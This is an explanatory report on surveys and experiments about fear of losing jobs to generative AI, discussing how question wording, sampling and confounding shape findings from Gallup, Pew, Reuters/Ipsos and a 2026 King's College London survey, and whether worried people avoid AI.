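# What surveys show about ChatGPT, fear for jobs and the choice to disengage

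## What the surveys measure

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to answer what a user types. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than a million people tried ChatGPT within days. Predictions of large job losses in fields such as law, journalism and software accompanied its release.

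Since then, pollsters and researchers have asked people what AI will do to employment, whether their own job is at risk, and what they plan to do about it. Eight cases, mostly surveys but including two randomised experiments, provide evidence on whether people who feel threatened pull back from AI tools, their work or their studies.

### Whose job, and which technology

Worry about jobs in general is the belief or fear that AI will cut employment across the economy. Anyone can hold a view on that, including pensioners and schoolchildren. In a typical question, Pew Research Center asked US adults whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, more jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years (*Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

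Worry about one's own job is the respondent's belief or fear that AI will take it. Someone can have this worry without worrying about jobs in general, or the reverse. A plumber may expect AI to eliminate many office jobs but not his own. A translator may believe that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys and still be fairly sure that she will lose hers.

Polls also differ in which technology they name as the threat to jobs. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026) reports a poll that asked workers how likely it was that new technology or automation would eliminate their current job within five years. A warehouse worker thinking of sorting robots could answer "very likely" to that question and "not at all likely" to the same question about generative AI.

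Finally, the surveys ask what respondents will do, such as use AI or avoid it, retrain, look for another employer or drop a course. How those answers relate to worry depends on which worry a survey measures. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026), a study of risk perception and AI use, averages four items into an index of concern about AI's effects on society. The index is meant to capture people's fears for others as well as for themselves, so a link between it and AI use would be weak evidence about people who are afraid for their own jobs.

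### Worry, likelihood and percent chance

Suppose a pollster puts these questions to two accountants:

- How worried are you that AI will take your job? (Very, fairly, not very, not at all)
- How likely is it that AI will take your job in the next two years? (Very, fairly, not very, not at all)
- From 0 to 100, what is the percent chance that AI will take your job in the next two years?

Answers to a survey question about job worries combine how likely people think they are to lose their jobs with how much the loss would hurt. For example, an accountant who puts her chance of losing her job at 5% might tick "very worried" because she is her family's only earner and has just taken on a mortgage. An older colleague who puts the chance at 60% might tick "not at all worried" because of plans to retire next spring. Ranking the two by worry would put them in the wrong order of expected risk.

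Psychologists distinguish cognitive job insecurity, a judgement of how likely one's job is to disappear or get worse, from affective job insecurity, the emotion that goes with that judgement. In *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring both because earlier research found that they have different causes and consequences.

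Asking workers how likely they are to lose their job should, at least in principle, get answers that don't depend on whether they have a mortgage, but the wording is vague. The General Social Survey in the United States has for decades offered workers four options on losing their job within twelve months: "very likely, fairly likely, not too likely, or not at all likely". Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, cites evidence that people read such phrases very differently. One person may use "fairly likely" to mean 30% and another to mean 70%.

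Some surveys ask for a subjective job-loss probability, which is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a respondent gives to losing their job within a stated time. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) give workers a short definition of generative AI, then ask for the probability that they will lose their job to it in the next two years. Researchers can average these numbers and check them for consistency. For example, a respondent's chance of losing their job to generative AI should not be higher than their chance of losing it for any reason over the same period.

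Researchers can also combine a worker's answers to two questions. Manski describes an American survey in which workers gave the percent chance that they would lose their job within a year, L, and the percent chance that their next job would be at least as good, S. The percent chance of losing the job and ending up worse off is then L × (100 − S)/100. For a worker who answers 20 and 40, it is 12%.

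People who answer on a 0–100 scale tend to round to multiples of 5 or 10, and some answer 50 when they mean "no idea". Even so, numerical answers predicted actual job losses somewhat better than verbal ones in a direct comparison. *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (Dickerson and Green, 2009) used a German panel, a survey of the same people year after year, that kept the wording of its job-loss question but switched from verbal options to a 0–100 scale in 1999. On average, though, workers in Germany and in a similar Australian panel gave chances about twice as large as the share who went on to lose their jobs. A stated 30% therefore helps distinguish more worried workers from less worried ones, but it is a poor forecast.

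The time horizon also changes the question. A worker who believes the risk is a steady 4% a year should put it at about 8% over two years, 18% over five and 56% over twenty, without any change in her view of AI. The risk may also change over time. Someone who thinks today's systems are too unreliable to replace anyone, but expects that to change in three years, should answer "no" when asked about a threat now, "unlikely" for the next two years and "likely" for the next five. A higher figure in a five-year poll than in a different two-year poll is therefore not evidence that fear has grown.

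### Three ways of pulling back

Disengagement means pulling back in response to AI, and the word needs an object each time.

Many people who do not use generative AI have not chosen to disengage from it. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian users and non-users, separates people who did not know of chatbots or could not use them from people who had decided against them. Only the second group could count as disengaged. Some users practise deliberate limiting, choosing to use AI less than they could. Fortune quotes Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI every week for mundane tasks but still makes her own slides because she spent time learning to make them well.

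*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) contrasts students who decide task by task how far to use AI with students who refuse it everywhere on principle. Both groups score low on a scale of reliance, but their reasons differ so much that when the researchers pooled them, the factors that predicted low reliance no longer made sense together.

Withdrawal behaviour is reduced effort, absence or steps toward leaving by someone who is still employed. Organisational psychologists measured it long before ChatGPT, in studies of stress and mistreatment. *Sexual and Bystander Harassment Among Part-Time Employees*, for example, uses one set of questions about how often people are late, absent, missing from meetings or doing poor work. Another set, called "job withdrawal", covers how often they think of quitting and how likely and desirable quitting seems,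 so people can score high on it before they have acted.

The signs of disengagement from study are giving up on learning tasks, avoiding them, or quitting a course. *The Educational Situation Quality Model* adds lack of interest, so a student who attends every class can still count as disengaged.

These forms of disengagement can occur separately. Pisone's refusal to hand over her slides is disengagement from the tool, but it seems to reflect attachment to her work. An employee who has stopped caring about the work might let ChatGPT write everything.

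### Wishes, intentions and behaviour

"I would rather not use AI" expresses a wish, "I will not use AI for my reports this year" expresses an intention, and an account log with no activity records behaviour. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, place wishes at the start of the path to action and intentions one step before the action. In their account, a person has to weigh a wish against other wishes and consider whether it is feasible before forming an intention. An employee whose manager expects AI-drafted reports may wish to avoid the tool without ever forming an intention to do so.

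Intentions are also a limited guide to behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reviews research mostly on health and exercise. In studies that measure people's intentions and then their later behaviour, the two correlate at about 0.40 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When experimenters change people's intentions, the effect on behaviour is only 0.08 to 0.18. Part of the correlation in the first kind of study therefore probably comes from something other than intention, such as habit.

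Self-reported behaviour is better evidence than stated intention, but people often misreport their own use of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did so when given the task. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used chatbots and then shared their usage data. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Someone who tells a pollster that they avoid AI may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

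### The chain from belief to behaviour

The claim that fear of AI makes people disengage has several steps. A person first comes to believe something about AI, such as that it can translate contracts. The belief then becomes a perceived threat, which is the person's judgement that AI endangers their job, skills or standing, whatever the real risk. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* notes that people can feel insecure in a stable workplace and safe in one that is about to cut their job. The perceived threat then has to make the person intend to pull back, and the person has to act on that intention.

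Any step can fail. The translator may think AI translates well but expect clients to keep paying for her signature, or she may feel threatened and decide to master the tool. Even if every link is real, belief and behaviour may be only weakly correlated. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.4 and nothing else ties belief to behaviour. In a simple linear chain the correlations multiply, so belief and behaviour correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. In a survey of a thousand people, that would be barely distinguishable from zero.

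Even a sizeable correlation between feeling threatened by AI and avoiding it would not prove that the threat drives people away. People who never open ChatGPT may feel more threatened because they know it mainly from alarming headlines or fear falling behind colleagues who use it. A third factor, such as an anxious temperament, could also make a person both see danger in AI and shy away from new software in general. Dickerson and Green raise a version of this problem for job-loss fears, which is that personal traits may be linked both to pessimism and to holding precarious jobs.

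A third cause can also hide an effect, or reverse it. The likeliest candidate is occupational exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up. It belongs to the occupation, so two paralegals have the same exposure even if one uses ChatGPT daily and the other never has. Exposed workers have more reason to feel threatened and also more use for the tool. Take 100 copywriters and 100 gardeners, with invented numbers:

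| | Feel threatened | of whom use AI | Do not feel threatened | of whom use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Gardeners | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Together | 90 | 49 (54%) | 110 | 34 (31%) |

Workers who feel threatened by AI use it less than others in the same occupation, but when all occupations are combined, threatened workers use it more. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people in similar jobs, but only for causes they measured. Even then, they can't tell whether feeling threatened affects how much people use AI or the reverse.

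A randomised experiment gets round this. Researchers assign people to conditions at random, so the groups do not differ on average in anything else, including keenness and ability, whether measured or not. They can therefore attribute a later difference in outcomes to the condition, allowing for luck. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers chose at random which students were allowed to use AI for a learning task. Permission raised logged use of the provided ChatGPT accounts by 66 percentage points and self-reported use of AI by 61 points.

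Because researchers cannot assign fear itself, experiments instead assign people to read an article about layoffs or use ChatGPT for half an hour, then measure whether their fear or behaviour changes. Such an experiment tests one causal link over a short time. Evidence that using AI raises fear, for example, would not show that fear reduces AI use.

### Who answers

Most polls aim to describe a population by surveying a sample of it. In a random sample, researchers choose whom to invite by chance, for example from a list of home addresses. Some online surveys instead draw respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who sign up through advertisements or reward sites.

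Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The randomly recruited panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples also understated by 12 points the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week, which matters for any survey about jobs.

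Opt-in polls can still be roughly accurate on broad questions that everyone answers. Pew Research Center's methods chief explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future* that these polls do worse on young adults and on rare behaviour, partly because some people rush through for the reward and tend to answer "yes". For example, if 2% of workers have quit over AI, and 5% of a sample are bogus respondents who say yes to everything, the poll will show about 7%. Random samples can also mislead if pollsters weight them badly.

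Random selection is different from random assignment. An experiment that randomly assigns paid volunteers can show that ChatGPT changed their minds, but it remains uncertain how far other people would react the same way. Surveying a perfect random sample once can give the share of workers who both fear AI and avoid it, but can't show whether the fear contributed to the avoidance.

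## American polls from 2017 to 2026: Gallup's question about obsolete jobs

The polling company Gallup first asked American workers in 2017 whether they worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Unlike most polls about AI and jobs, the series includes answers from before ChatGPT, which came out five years later.

### The question and the sample

Gallup telephones a random sample of adults in August for a survey on work and education. It asks those in full- or part-time work whether they are "worried or not worried" about a list of things "happening to you, personally, in the near future". One item in the 2023 questionnaire is "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023). The others are lay-offs, shorter hours, lower wages, reduced benefits and the company moving jobs overseas.

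The question measures worry about one's own job, but only loosely. It doesn't mention AI, so the answers also reflect fear of robots and self-checkout machines. It doesn't define "near future", and respondents can't say "somewhat worried", so people with mild doubts have to choose between worried and not worried. The order of the questions may also affect the answers. In 2023 interviewers always asked about lay-offs, hours, wages and benefits before obsolescence, so respondents had already considered four other ways their job could get worse. As long as Gallup keeps the order the same, though, this should affect every year about equally.

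Gallup asks this question only of people in work, and the samples are small. It reached 1,014 adults in 2023, of whom 491 had a job, and 1,200 adults in 2026, of whom 507 had a job (Gallup, 2026). News reports can easily miss the difference between adults and workers. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, applies the 2026 result to "Americans" and gives the sample as 1,200.

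### The series

| August of | Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% |
| 2018 | 15% |
| 2019 | 17% |
| 2021 | 15% |
| 2023 | 22% |
| 2025 | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% |

In 2017 Gallup's interviewers said "obsolete or unnecessary". The second word gave people another reason to say yes, so if anything the 13% is slightly too high compared with later years. The change in wording therefore can't explain the rise.

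Worry rose by seven points between 2021 and 2023, and by another seven between 2025 and 2026. Lydia Saad, Gallup's director of US social research, told Axios for *New office lingo* (2023) that ChatGPT looked like the "obvious catalyst" for the 2023 rise. The timing fits, and none of the other five worries on the list rose by a statistically significant amount over those two years, which makes general gloom about the economy a poor explanation. But worry has not grown in step with the use of ChatGPT, which spread much further between 2023 and 2025 while the share of workers who were worried slipped from 22% to 20%.

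The share of workers worried about being laid off peaked at 31% in August 2009, after the financial crisis, and was still 29% in 2013. About the same share now worry about technology.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the 27%, but its headline goes a bit further than the question, which was about jobs becoming obsolete. Sputnik reports that 24% of workers were worried about being laid off in 2026, so at least 3% must have been worried about their job becoming obsolete but not about being laid off. Perhaps they expect their employer to move them to other work, or think their job will become obsolete slowly, after the "near future" has passed.

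### Is a seven-point rise more than luck?

Suppose no worker had changed their mind between August 2025 and August 2026. Two samples of 500 would still give slightly different percentages, depending on who picked up the phone. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For two separate random samples it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who said "worried" and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of workers. Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.27 and n₂ is 507. For 2025, assume n₁ = 500, in line with the other two years:

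SE = √[ 0.16/500 + 0.1971/507 ] ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The threshold here is 5.2 points, so the seven-point difference is significant.

The simple formula for the margin of error applies when every interview counts equally, but Gallup weights its interviews. If too few young men answer the phone, Gallup gives more weight to each one who does, so the result depends more on which young men happen to answer. Gallup's published margin of error includes this extra noise. For 507 workers, the simple formula gives a maximum margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/507), or 4.4 points, while Gallup publishes 6. About 267 unweighted interviews would also give a margin of 6 points, so the 507 weighted interviews carry roughly as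 much information as 267 unweighted ones.

Putting 267 into the formula for both years raises the standard error to 3.7 points and the threshold to 7.2, which the seven-point rise just misses. If the 2025 survey was as precise as the 2023 one, which had a published margin of 5 points, the threshold is 6.7 and the rise just passes. Gallup rounds these numbers, so the published figures aren't precise enough to show whether the rise passes. The one-year rise in 2026 is probably real, but the evidence for it is borderline.

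The evidence for the longer trend is much stronger. The same method gives a threshold below 7 points for the change from 2017 to 2026, and the actual change was 14 points. The 7-point rise from 15% to 22% between 2021 and 2023 also exceeds its threshold, which is about 5.5 points if the 2021 survey was as precise as the 2023 one.

### Which workers became more worried

Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* attributes the 2023 rise almost entirely to college graduates. The share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24%. The 2023 sample included 239 graduates. Assuming a similar number in 2021, the 12-point rise exceeds the roughly 7 points needed for statistical significance.

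"Almost entirely" may be a little strong, though. Graduates made up about 40% of the weighted sample in 2023, and a 12-point rise among 40% of workers adds about five points to the total. The other two points may have come from rounding, a different share of graduates in the two samples, or a small rise among non-graduates.

The finding makes sense if ChatGPT was the cause. Before 2023, the popular picture of automation was a robot in a warehouse, and graduates could reasonably think it had little to do with them. A program that writes reports and computer code is closer to what many of them do all day. In 2023, though, graduates only caught up with everyone else. The most worried workers were those with no education beyond high school (32%) and those in households earning less than $50,000 (36%). Those two figures come from 78 and 80 interviews, so either could easily be ten points off.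 Among workers with some college but no degree, only 16% were worried.

Worry about obsolete jobs rose more among younger workers than older ones. According to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, 17% of workers aged 18 to 34 and 17% of those aged 35 to 54 were worried in 2021. By 2023 the figures were 28% for the younger group and 23% for the middle group, compared with 14% for workers aged 55 and over. Men and women were about equally worried, at 22% and 23%.

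In 2026, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, against 19% of those aged 45 and over. *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a report by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, adds that the younger group's figure was up eight points in a year and 24 points since 2017. The change among older workers can be estimated roughly. For the overall figure to be 27%, the younger group must make up a little over half of the sample. If the same was true in 2025, when 26% of the younger group and 20% of all workers were worried, then about 13% of the older group were. The older group's figure would then have risen by about six points, nearly as much as the younger group's. The latest rise, if it is real, seems to have been fairly similar across the two age groups.

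Bernama reports that 29% of graduates and 25% of workers without a degree were worried in 2026, but it may have swapped the two groups. The same article says graduates were also more worried in 2017, at 15% against 10%, whereas Gallup wrote in 2023 that workers without a degree had previously been much more concerned. A four-point gap between two groups of around 250 people could easily be due to chance, so the 2026 figures support at most the conclusion that graduates are no longer the less worried group.

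### How wording moves the answer

Gallup, Pew Research Center, the polling firms Verasight and Harris, and Reuters with the pollster Ipsos have all asked Americans about technology and work since the summer of 2025. The share giving the worried or pessimistic answer ranged from 18% to 71%.

| Pollster and date | Who answered | What they were worried about or expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | Workers | Own job very or somewhat likely to go within five years because of new technology, automation, robots or AI | 18% |
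| Verasight, winter 2025–26 | All adults | AI taking own job in 2026 | 23% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Workers | Technology making own job obsolete in the near future | 27% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | All adults | AI putting them or someone in their household out of work | 53% |
| Harris for ETS, 2026 | Workers | Becoming obsolete for lack of needed skills | 58% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | All adults | AI putting too many people out of work permanently | 71% |
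| Pew, June 2026 | All adults | AI leading to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% |

The share is nine points lower on Gallup's February question than on its question about obsolete jobs. Two differences in wording should have pushed it up: the February question covers five years, presumably longer than the "near future", and it names robots and AI as well as technology in general. The most likely reason for the lower share is that the February question is about likelihood and the other is about worry, and people can worry about a small risk. The February question's word "eliminated" is also more final than "obsolete".

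Gallup put the February question to 23,717 workers. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reports that the 18% was up from 15% in 2025. This three-point rise is smaller than the seven-point jump in August, but it is better evidence of growing fear if the 2025 sample was also in the thousands, because the margin of error for a sample as large as February's is around one point. The share who think their job is *very* likely to go has been only 3% to 4% in most surveys since 2023, according to Makridis in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, an article for Gallup.

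The 23% in Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) is a share of all adults, including the 28% who said they do not work. Among those who do work, it comes to 32%, higher than Gallup's 27% even though Verasight's question covers a single year. Most of the people Verasight counts as worried answered "somewhat concerned", and only 7% of all adults were "very concerned".

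The Harris figure is more than twice Gallup's, and both use the word "obsolete". But the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026) describes a fear that the *worker* will become obsolete for lack of needed skills. An accountant who has put off learning new software can have that fear without expecting accountancy to disappear.

Reuters and Ipsos widened the question from the respondent to the household in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A retired man can now say yes on behalf of his daughter. As a rough illustration, if 27% of workers worry about their own job, and partners' worries are unrelated to each other, then 1 − 0.73², or 47%, of two-earner couples contain at least one worried worker. That isn't far below 53%, without anyone being more afraid than in Gallup's poll. (Partners' worries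 probably do go together, which would lower the 47%, and plenty of households don't have two earners.)

The fall from 71% to 53% between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls is not evidence that people had become less worried. In August 2025, respondents said whether they were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" (Reuters, 2025). This is easy to agree with, because almost nobody wants *too many* people out of work, and it concerns everyone rather than just the respondent. Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs* describes the same 71% in its headline as fearing for their own jobs. Sampling error does not explain the gap, since both polls had more than 4,400 respondents and Daily Caller News Foundation gives a margin of two points for the June 2026 poll.

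The 71% in Pew's survey matches the Reuters/Ipsos number by coincidence, since Pew asked what people expect, not whether they worry. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the share expecting fewer jobs rose to 71% from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%, and among those 65 and over, most of whom have no job to lose, it rose from 58% to 63%. Gallup (2026), in research with Bentley University, also found that more Americans than in past years expect AI to cut the number of US jobs over the next decade.

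Americans are much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In a Fox News poll from March 2026, about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over five years, but about seven in ten employed voters were not very or not at all concerned about their own jobs. British polls show the same kind of gap.

Policy questions are an even less direct measure of personal fear, because people who feel safe can still want the government to protect others. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. Eight in ten said that protecting US workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, and 64% said that AI was developing too quickly.

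Party loyalty seems to matter more as the question moves away from the respondent's own job. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 21% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats worried about their job becoming obsolete. On the household question in June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks in general very serious. Gallup's poll was taken three years before the others, and AI may simply have become a more partisan subject in that time. But answers to the broader questions probably also partly reflect politics.

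### Early polls that named ChatGPT

In early 2023, five months before Gallup got its 22%, Harris surveyed nearly 4,000 adults for Fortune and asked about ChatGPT by name. Leonhardt (2023), in *Some workers are worried that ChatGPT will replace their jobs*, reports that about 40% of workers familiar with ChatGPT were concerned that it would replace their jobs entirely. Naming the product probably raised the share, as did leaving out people who hadn't heard of it. In the spring of 2023, people who had heard of ChatGPT often did work that it could do.

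In the Harris survey, 74% of the same workers, those familiar with ChatGPT, had used it for work. Since 40% feared that it would replace them, and 40 + 74 is 114, at least 14% must have been in both groups. So at least a third of the workers who feared being replaced by ChatGPT had already used it for their job, and the true share could be far higher.

Pew Research Center's early poll on ChatGPT gave a much calmer picture. The headline finding of *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* was that few people expected chatbots to have a major impact on their own job, while more expected one in other industries. "Major impact" is a neutral phrase, so someone who hoped that ChatGPT would double her output should also have said yes.

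### From worry to behaviour

Workers' answers to Gallup about worry do not show what they will do, and comparing the trend in worry with figures on AI use helps little. Sanders (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Gallup's February survey found both more employees using AI frequently and more alarm about new technology replacing jobs. The newly worried may be the new users, or they may be people who still refuse to use AI while their calmer colleagues take it up. The totals would look the same in either case. Gallup also draws a new sample for each August poll, so researchers cannot go back to the people who were worried in 2023 and find out what they did next.

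The surveys behind the February figure are better for this purpose because they draw on a standing panel, and some of the same workers answer repeatedly. Makridis used four waves, from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. If fear mainly drove people away from AI, one would expect the opposite. But workers in occupations more exposed to generative AI were also more fearful, so, as with the copywriters and gardeners, this pattern could appear even if fear puts some people off using it.

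Makridis also compared the same workers at different times. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on engagement with their work than when they did not. That would move an average worker from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. This looks like modest disengagement from work, and the comparison rules out stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament, as the explanation.

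The analysis can't rule out the influence of something else that changed at the same time. If a company announces a restructuring, its employees may start to fear for their jobs, lose interest and send out applications because of it. People who have already stopped caring about their job could also start to suspect that they will be the first to go. Makridis writes in places as if AI use *raises* anxiety, but the data don't establish that.

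In Gallup's February survey, many of the workers who didn't use AI said they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or worried about data privacy. Fear for their jobs was less of a reason, according to Daily Sabah. This is evidence against the idea that fear is the main thing keeping workers away from AI, but it isn't very strong, because someone who finds the whole subject frightening might also say they prefer to work without it.

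## Britain in April 2026: worried, reluctant and still using AI

In April 2026, researchers at King's College London asked the same British workers, on the same scale, how worried they were about jobs in general and about their own job. In most of the American polls, these two measures come from different surveys, with different wording and dates. The researchers also asked people whether they would rather avoid AI and whether they expect to use it, which are questions closer to behaviour than those about worry.

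### Four samples

*AI and the Future of Work* (2026) is the first wave of a tracking survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the UK public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers, who are senior managers and directors in businesses with more than ten staff. The "workers" are the 1,215 people in the public sample who had a job.

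Opinium weighted the public sample to match the population on nine characteristics, including education and past votes. The study details don't mention random selection, so the respondents probably came from an opt-in panel. The figures could therefore be off by several points even after weighting.

| Share who hold each view (%) | Public | Workers | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
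| AI is mainly replacing workers now | 32 | 29 | 29 | 34 | 12* |
| AI will mainly be replacing workers in five years | 47 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 23* |
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 69 | 69 | 69 | 68 | 63 |
| Worried about AI replacing their own job | – | 38 | – | – | 45* |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57 | 54 | 56 | 55 | 37 |

*Employers answered about jobs in their own organisation.

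### Now and in five years

About a third of the public (32%) think AI is mainly replacing workers now, and 24% think it is mainly assisting them. Asked about five years' time, 47% expect replacement and 18% expect assistance. The share answering "don't know" barely changes, from 25% to 24%. The rise in expected replacement comes mostly from people who see little harm now. Fewer people choose assistance, and the share who think AI has no significant impact falls from 13% to 5%.

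The question asks about AI's main effect, so the answers show little about how large respondents think that effect is. For example, someone who believes AI has replaced a few thousand translators and done nothing else should answer "replacing".

A person who expects AI to threaten their job in 2031 can use ChatGPT today without contradicting their beliefs. They also have time to learn the tool or change career, so they have less reason to pull back now than someone who fears for their job this year.

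### The economy and one's own job

In the survey, 69% of workers were very or somewhat worried about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI", including 28% who were very worried. When asked about "your own job being replaced by AI", 38% were very or somewhat worried, including 16% who were very worried. So at least 31% of workers were worried about the economic impact but not about their own job.

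These workers' views could be consistent. If AI took one job in ten, nine workers in ten would keep theirs, but they might all pay higher taxes or lose customers.

Another pair of questions suggests that people also tend to see AI as worse for others than for themselves. Opinium asked a random half of the public whether AI tools are making *people's* ability to think for themselves better or worse, and 60% said worse. It asked the other half about their *own* ability, and 27% said worse. Part of the gap arises because 18% of the second half said they don't use AI tools, an option the first half didn't have. Excluding them raises the 27% to 33%, still far below 60%. Simperl (2026) puts the two patterns side by side in her slides on the survey, *More fear than hope*, and sums up the one on jobs as "other jobs are at risk, not ours".

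Workers with a higher education qualification were more likely to be worried about their own job (45%) than workers without one (34%). With 740 and 457 interviews respectively, the 11-point difference is larger than chance would normally produce, even allowing for weighting. Worry about the economic impact of job losses showed no such difference by education. One possible explanation is that worry about one's own job depends partly on what people think AI can do in it. Among graduate workers, 49% said that AI can already do at least some of their daily work to their standard, compared with 33% of non-graduates.

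Graduate workers were also more excited than non-graduates about AI making their own job easier or more interesting (41% to 28%). A group can therefore be both more afraid of AI and keener on it, which does not fit well with the idea that fear simply drives people away.

Other British polls give higher or lower figures for personal worry, depending on the wording. The Independent's *Nearly two-thirds of young adults fear AI will take their jobs* reports that 51% of working adults were anxious about AI's impact on their employment, in a poll for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. That question also covered AI changing a job, so more people should say they are anxious than if it had asked about replacement alone. Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), asked a random sample to choose from a list of negative effects AI could have on their lives. Nearly half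 of people under 50, including those without a job, chose the risk to their job. Across all adults the share was one in three, according to Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. People can choose a possible risk from a list without worrying about it, so these figures are hard to compare with the 38%.

### The public and employers

Among the public, 57% think AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment. Only 37% of employers agree, and 49% expect AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 17% of the public. The public are also more likely to have no view (26% against 14%). Among people with a view, 77% of the public and 43% of employers expect far more losses than gains.

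The researchers offered only those two views and "don't know", so people who expect AI to destroy slightly more jobs than it creates, without mass unemployment, had no answer that fitted. Some of the 57% may hold this view.

Employers are optimistic about the economy as a whole, but 22% of the 460 that use AI have made roles redundant or reduced hiring specifically because of it. If AI meant that they needed fewer people, half of all employers would see the cuts as a straightforward business decision or a positive step for efficiency. 26% expect AI to replace more than a quarter of the entry-level roles in their own organisation within three years, and 44% of the public expect the same for entry-level roles in general.

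### Wishing to avoid AI and expecting to use it

In the survey, 48% of the public agreed that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 22% disagreed. But 43% agreed that they will use AI in the future, and 26% disagreed. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) suggests that sceptical people are "making pragmatic choices".

The totals alone don't establish this. 48 and 43 add up to only 91, so the people who would rather avoid AI and those who will use it could be entirely different people. The table gives the two extremes that fit the published totals, as percentages of the public. "Undecided" includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed and those who didn't know.

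| | Will use AI | Undecided | Will not use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Least overlap* | | | | |
| Would rather avoid AI | 0 | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Everyone else | 43 | 9 | 0 | 52 |
| *Greatest overlap* | | | | |
| Would rather avoid AI | 43 | 5 | 0 | 48 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 26 | 26 | 52 |

Neither extreme is plausible. The second would mean that everyone who plans to use AI would rather avoid it. If the two answers were unrelated, 21% of the public (0.48 × 0.43) would give both. The true figure is probably lower, because people who dislike AI are presumably less likely to plan on using it.

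Only 26% say they will not use AI, so at least 22% of the public, nearly half of the reluctant group, would rather avoid it but do not rule it out.

The same person can easily give both answers, because "I would rather avoid" is a wish and "I will use" is closer to a prediction. A receptionist may dislike AI and still expect her employer to bring in an AI booking system. A quarter of workers say their employer encourages them to use AI, although 42% say they have had no clear guidance either way. The "I will use" statement also doesn't specify when or how much, so someone who expects to use AI twice a year should agree with it.

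There is also better evidence that mixed feelings are common. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that 77% were enthusiastic about the potential benefits of large language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. The respondents came from an opt-in site and most had a degree, so the public as a whole is probably less enthusiastic. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* likewise finds that concern does not appear to be stopping regular use.

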